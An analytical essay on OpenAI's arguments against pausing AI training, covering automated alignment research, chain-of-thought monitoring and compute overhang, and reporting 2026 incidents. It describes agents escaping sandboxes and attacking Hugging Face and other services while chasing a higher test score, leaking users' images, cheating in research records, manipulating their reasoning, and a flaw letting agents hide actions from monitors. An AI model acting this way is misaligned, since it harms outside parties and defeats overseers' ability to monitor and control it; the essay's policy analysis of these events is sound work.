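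These experiments support using capable models to do alignment research more strongly than they support using them as its subjects. The agents ran on one of the most capable models of the time, but the models they studied in April were tiny, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable connection strengths in a network). The agents' model was already on the market, so Anthropic could have kept using it for alignment research during a pause in training. The experiments therefore show that capable models are useful, but they don't show that developers must keep building stronger ones.

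### The circularity objection

Leike and his coauthors conceded in 2022 that an AI able to help with alignment might itself need aligning first. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pressed Leike on this in 2023. Filan argued that a good automated researcher would have to be creative, plan towards goals and understand misalignment very well, and that a system with those abilities might already be dangerous. He asked what problems would be left for the system to solve if people could make it safe.

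Leike replied that nobody knows the order in which AI will acquire these skills. Developers could measure a model's skill at dangerous tasks, such as copying itself out of the company's computers, and compare that with how useful it is for alignment research. He also thought the system would not need long-term goals. People could give it small tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after a paper, and combine the results. Filan objected that choosing the next experiment requires a view of the whole project. Leike answered that people could put the broader aims in the instructions and reward the model for each suggestion, without ever training it on the outcome of a years-long project.

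That answer was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Developers have since built agents that work alone for long periods, and OpenAI's automated research interns take on tasks that would take a person days. The July 2026 model that got out of its sandbox was one of these long-running systems. Leike's small tasks remain possible, but the industry has chosen to automate research with long-running agents instead.

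The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), gives a better reply to the charge of circularity. Building a trustworthy alignment researcher can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and is probably much easier. If people could build the superintelligence alone, they could also build the researcher and then have its help with the rest. Carlsmith also points out that people can keep supervising the system's work, so using it doesn't mean handing over to it completely. On this view, the developer needs only enough trust in the system to begin, and can build up more along the way.

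This removes the logical circle but leaves the practical problem of telling good research from bad. The 2022 claim was that checking alignment research is easier than producing it. Leike adds in *Alignment is not solved* that people should be able to follow what a human-level system is doing, since alignment research is their own field.

Carlsmith thinks the difficulty of evaluating alignment research depends on the type of research. It is easy to check whether a model's score on a test went up, and scientists are fairly good at judging experiments and mathematics. But some alignment questions are more like philosophy, and people have a poor record of settling those by thinking about them. He suggests automating the experimental work first and using it to improve the methods for judging the rest.

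In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute are more pessimistic. They argue that even an AI that isn't trying to deceive anyone could produce a convincing but badly wrong conclusion that its successor is safe. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes.

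Several studies provide less assurance when they share the same mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that ten studies each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw in a new model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, they could all miss the flaw one time in ten. A reviewer who treats the studies as independent will then be far too confident that they would have caught the flaw.

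Leike suggests that models could replicate their most interesting results many times to build confidence in them. Repetition catches random errors, but a model that repeats its own work will probably repeat its misjudgements too, which is a serious problem for this suggestion. Leike acknowledges that his team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria for success, despite working on them for much of the year. He hopes to get around this difficulty by concentrating on research with measurable results.

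Automation may also speed up work on capabilities more than work on alignment. Leike argued in 2023 that alignment would gain more from extra workers because its research community was much smaller. His argument holds only if alignment researchers get their share of the computing power, which his own team apparently did not. Simon Lermen, in *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, expects capabilities to gain more. Carlsmith's distinction supports Lermen, since progress in capabilities is usually easier to score. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* that it "cannot assume" alignment and safety will keep pace.

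### Whether developers can monitor the helper

If people can't check all of an AI's research, they have to rely partly on evidence that the AI itself is trustworthy. Pachocki described weaknesses in both of the main ways of training a model to be aligned.

One method rewards good behaviour during reinforcement learning, which works well on average but can fail in situations the training did not cover. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems followed a rule against manipulating people but still violated the spirit of their training in other ways. The other method trains the model on examples of aligned thinking. If developers then train it hard enough on very difficult goals, it can learn to use good-sounding thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal. An automated researcher would need a lot of such training.

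Pachocki therefore thinks being able to test alignment is, for now, arguably more important than the training methods. OpenAI's main tool for this has been chain-of-thought monitoring. If developers reward only the results of a model's reasoning, not the reasoning itself, the model has no direct incentive in training to hide bad intentions in its reasoning. OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users mainly to avoid pressure to train that reasoning to look acceptable.

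Pachocki now reports that OpenAI can rely on this tool less and less. Models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and improvements in their initial training let them do more without writing any reasoning down. Pachocki hopes to repair the method, partly by combining it with monitors that read a network's internal activity. He expects that confidence in monitoring will increasingly limit AI progress.

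This weakens the second premise in a way OpenAI has not fully answered. A stronger model may be a better alignment researcher but still be less useful for alignment if people can no longer tell when to believe it. Progress in AI made chain-of-thought monitoring possible, but further progress is now eroding it. In its August experiment, Anthropic found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of them, because Opus 4.8 still tended to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but it warned that future models might not.

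## Compute overhang and the case against pausing, from 2023 to OpenAI's own pauses

OpenAI's third premise is that pausing training would build up a compute overhang, which developers could use all at once when they resumed. Yet in 2026 the company paused its own training twice.

### The reasoning of 2023

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, OpenAI explained why it thought an early AGI with a slow takeoff would be safest. An early start seemed likely to make coordination easier, and it would slow the takeoff by leaving less of a compute overhang.

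*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* is an attempt by two outsiders to state this case as strongly as possible. It concedes that AGI arriving later with an equally slow takeoff would be even safer, but argues that a later takeoff probably wouldn't be slow. When the post appeared, the frontier labs were few, Western and unusually cautious, and more competitors might join them over time. Altman had also noted that AGI seemed to need so much computing power that the world would know who was building it, but that may stop being true if the world waits long enough.

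So the proposal is to give up time before takeoff in exchange for time during it, when researchers can experiment on very powerful systems and governments can respond to something they have seen. Suppose going faster removes a year before takeoff and adds six months during it. For the trade to be worthwhile, a month of safety work during takeoff must be worth more than two months of work beforehand. If going faster adds only three months, a month during takeoff must be worth more than four beforehand.

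One reader of the post objected that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. A lab can certainly make AGI arrive sooner, but it may not get the extra time later.

### A worked example

Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run grows fourfold a year, and governments forbid any run larger than today's for two years while chip makers keep making progress. The table shows the largest run a developer could carry out, with today's set at 1. The numbers are illustrative.

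| Years from now | No pause | Two-year pause | Two-year pause with chips growing twofold a year | Two-year pause, then a limit that rises in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 32 | 32 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 64 | 64 | 16 | 64 |

When the simple pause ends, developers can jump 16-fold in one step. That only brings them level with where they would have been without a pause, so on these assumptions the pause doesn't make the most powerful systems arrive any sooner. But developers go straight from a model trained with 1 unit to one trained with 16, skipping the 4-unit model that researchers would otherwise have had a year to study. This undermines OpenAI's plan to learn about each model from the one before. In return, researchers get an extra year in which today's models are still the strongest.

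The jump shrinks if the pause also slows the growth in chips, which it might, since companies that can't train larger models have less reason to buy chips. If growth falls to twofold a year during the pause, developers can scale up only fourfold afterwards, and they stay a year behind the no-pause path even once growth recovers. A limit on chip production would shrink the jump further. Another reader of *Short timelines* thought a limit on chips would be easier to coordinate than one on software, because chip making depends on a fragile supply chain spread over several countries.

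Governments could also lift the limit gradually. In the last column, the limit rises to 4 units at the end of the second year and then quadruples every six months. Developers catch up by the end of the third year without jumping more than fourfold at a time, and researchers get six months with each intermediate model. The overhang is therefore a much stronger argument against ending a pause all at once than against starting one.

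### Better algorithms

Developers also learn to get more out of the same chips. Suppose better algorithms triple the value of each chip every year. After two years without any frontier training, the effective jump is 16 × 9 = 144-fold. The no-pause path would also have reached at least 144, so the paused developers still don't overtake it. If the rule only caps the size of training runs, progress continues, because developers can keep training at the old size with better methods. These intermediate models reach the equivalent of 3 units after one year and 9 after two, so the jump at the end is 16-fold again.

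Pachocki observed that meaningful algorithmic progress tends to come with access to computing power. If so, even a limit on computing power alone would slow algorithmic progress, and the pause would gain more time than the table suggests.

Algorithmic progress is a bigger problem for a long pause. With the same threefold yearly improvement, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 after two years and about 400 after five. Governments could probably detect a run on 100,000 chips but might well miss one on 400. This seems a better objection to a long pause than the jump in capabilities when it ends, because lifting the limit in steps would reduce the jump but wouldn't make small runs easier to detect.

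In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander reconstructed a version of the overhang argument that concerns algorithms. If researchers leave easy algorithmic improvements undiscovered, an AI slightly smarter than people could find them and quickly make itself much smarter. Finding most of them now would make computing power the limit, and it grows slowly and conspicuously.

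*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* agrees that unused improvements in software are the largest overhang and the one that takeoff uses up fastest. However, its results don't favour spending more now. If AGI comes early, investment will probably not have peaked when takeoff begins, because companies will still have plenty of room to buy more chips. In that case, raising investment makes takeoff significantly faster. If investment will have peaked by then anyway, raising it earlier doesn't change the maximum speed. The results depend on the model's assumptions, but they show that OpenAI's 2023 claim could be wrong even about the direction of the effect.

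### OpenAI's own demand for chips

In February 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in the post *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* that if a large stock of computing power makes takeoff dangerous, a company that worries about takeoff should hesitate to add to that stock. OpenAI has kept expanding. Altman discussed the company's own chip team in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, and OpenAI has asked partner countries to invest in Stargate, its American data-centre project. In 2025 Altman saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment in AI to stop soon, PC Gamer reported.

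OpenAI could reply that chips already in use are not an overhang, and that its rivals would buy any chips it left on the market. In September 2026, demand for Astra was straining OpenAI's capacity so much that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. But a developer can switch chips from serving customers to training models or running thousands of automated researchers. The more chips it owns when it reaches AGI, the faster it can advance from there. Lovely's criticism therefore still applies to the version of the premise that OpenAI needs, which is about the speed of takeoff.

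### Promises to slow down later

Going fast now in order to go slowly later works only if somebody does slow down, and Alexander doubted that anyone would. He compared Altman's document to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. There may be no single point at which the threat becomes real, and a company that profits from continuing will be inclined to wait for proof that may never come.

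Alexander also argued that harmless chatbots shorten the time left for alignment research. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had moved their estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which would leave researchers 8 years instead of 20, though he thought the forecasters had probably overreacted. Losing that time is worthwhile if a leading lab can build a lead and use it to work on safety just before AI becomes dangerous, but Alexander pointed out that OpenAI's leads had lasted only months. The alignment researchers he spoke to already had as much work as they could handle with existing models. He wanted OpenAI to specify what would trigger its promises and what it would then do.

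Altman was still arguing for speed in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that he described AI as a race and said that if OpenAI did not move quickly, someone else would. He also wrote in an essay that year that "the takeoff has started" (quoted in *Thanks For the Memos*).

Altman's tone changed in July 2026, when he said after the Hugging Face attack that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to "harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios. A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of the leading labs published their letter calling for tools to slow development. They asked for "the option to buy time", as CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* (2026) reported. Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the letter, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

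By August Altman was saying "I think it is a good time to slow down", and attributed the decision to research observations showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Techmeme's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's decision to pace its AI development*. In September he told Axios that labs would have to slow releases so that their controls could catch up (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that he accepted slowing down would have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile.

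Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards that a developer must meet before continuing. Auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce these standards. He also wrote that greatly accelerating AI research in the short term was not necessarily the right collective choice, even though OpenAI was directing its own research towards AI that improves itself.

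### The Hugging Face incident and the first pause

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its AI agents were attacking Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that thousands of agents escaped their sandbox and hundreds took part in the attack. The agents also hacked four other services (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI later acknowledged dozens more incidents, including some that affected government websites in the United States and Australia and some in which agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

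*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's response. OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it isolated its systems from one another and from the internet. It delayed its largest planned run for longer and continued with smaller ones.

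The company also found that it had not been monitoring all the training and testing in which models used tools. It began requiring this monitoring for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. At the fourfold growth rate in the example above, a developer's computing power would grow by that much in about seven weeks.

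Meanwhile, OpenAI was testing Astra. On 7 August 2026, it disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out a Critical level of hacking ability, and on 1 September it confirmed the rating. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

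OpenAI decided that the safeguards were good enough to release Astra. It had restarted the large training run on 28 August, although some smaller experiments were still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

### The second pause

On 20 September, just over three weeks after the large run restarted, another agent reached the internet without permission. During an information-search test, it found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. This did far less harm than the July incident, but it happened after OpenAI had tightened its security. The company stopped running its most capable models and paused training until it had fixed the security gap and tested the system again. According to Kahn, the research firm Transluce also found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack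 a cryptocurrency exchange that weekend.

OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October with no internet access. The second pause lasted 11 days at most. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company announced the resumption on 23 October. The day before the announcement, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

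### Whether the pauses contradict the argument

The pauses were too short to test the overhang premise, and nobody skipped a generation of models because of them. If available computing power grows fourfold a year, it rises by about 5% in two weeks and 17% in six.

OpenAI's pauses fit the conditions Altman described in 2023 quite well. He said then that slowing down at critical junctures would probably be important, and OpenAI slowed down after its agents had attacked other companies. The pauses also follow from the idea of trading early time for later time. If takeoff had started by 2025, as Altman wrote, the saved time was supposed to be most useful in this period, and a lab that still refused to slow down would have given up the early time for no benefit.

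The pauses are evidence against the broader claim that stopping training sets back safety research as much as everything else. OpenAI used the time to improve its containment, monitoring and alignment training, and it moved safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first. But that work still had to wait for the move, so the pause interrupted some of the research that OpenAI says needs capable models. A pause that stopped only larger training runs, and left researchers free to use existing models in secure conditions, would avoid most of this disruption.

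Alexander's doubts are partly justified. OpenAI did slow down, at considerable expense, which a company making empty promises would not have done. But it acted after serious harm to outsiders, and it decided for itself when training was safe enough to resume. The escape on 20 September suggests that it resumed too early the first time.

### Competition and defence

A lab that slows down alone may let a less careful rival pass it. Axios described this as a prisoner's dilemma. Every lab might prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but each does best by racing while the others hold back. Without a way to check and enforce an agreement, they all race. Siddiqui reported that Altman discussed a joint slowdown with his staff in September 2026, but that he might not be able to get competitors to agree.

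This objection is strong against a long pause by one company and fairly weak against a short one. OpenAI launched Astra between its two pauses, so a few weeks' delay did not stop it from competing. For longer pauses, the objection supports the shared and enforced safety bars that Pachocki wants, and it does not justify racing if such bars are possible. Such bars would also limit the overhang if regulators raised the permitted level of training in steps as evidence of safety improved.

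Pachocki's remaining argument for speed is defence. He thinks attackers will have powerful AI and some AI agents may pursue goals of their own, so people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new forms of protection. This argument depends on how soon somebody else will build a dangerous system, whereas the overhang premise depends on how fast chips accumulate. A pause that bound everyone would delay the attackers too.

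Defence also depends on alignment, since a defensive system that people can't trust adds to the danger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's and were supposed to be in a test. Pachocki accepts that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness.

Defenders also need time to act on what AI finds. During the second pause, OpenAI's agents discovered a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but they released a new version only after OpenAI told them about the flaw. A smarter model might have found it sooner, but people still had to publish the update, and everyone who runs the software still has to install it. Pachocki wrote that there is only a narrow window in which to secure critical systems with the best models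 available. A narrow window is a good reason to use existing models for defence immediately, but it is a reason to train stronger ones quickly only if attackers are about to get them anyway.
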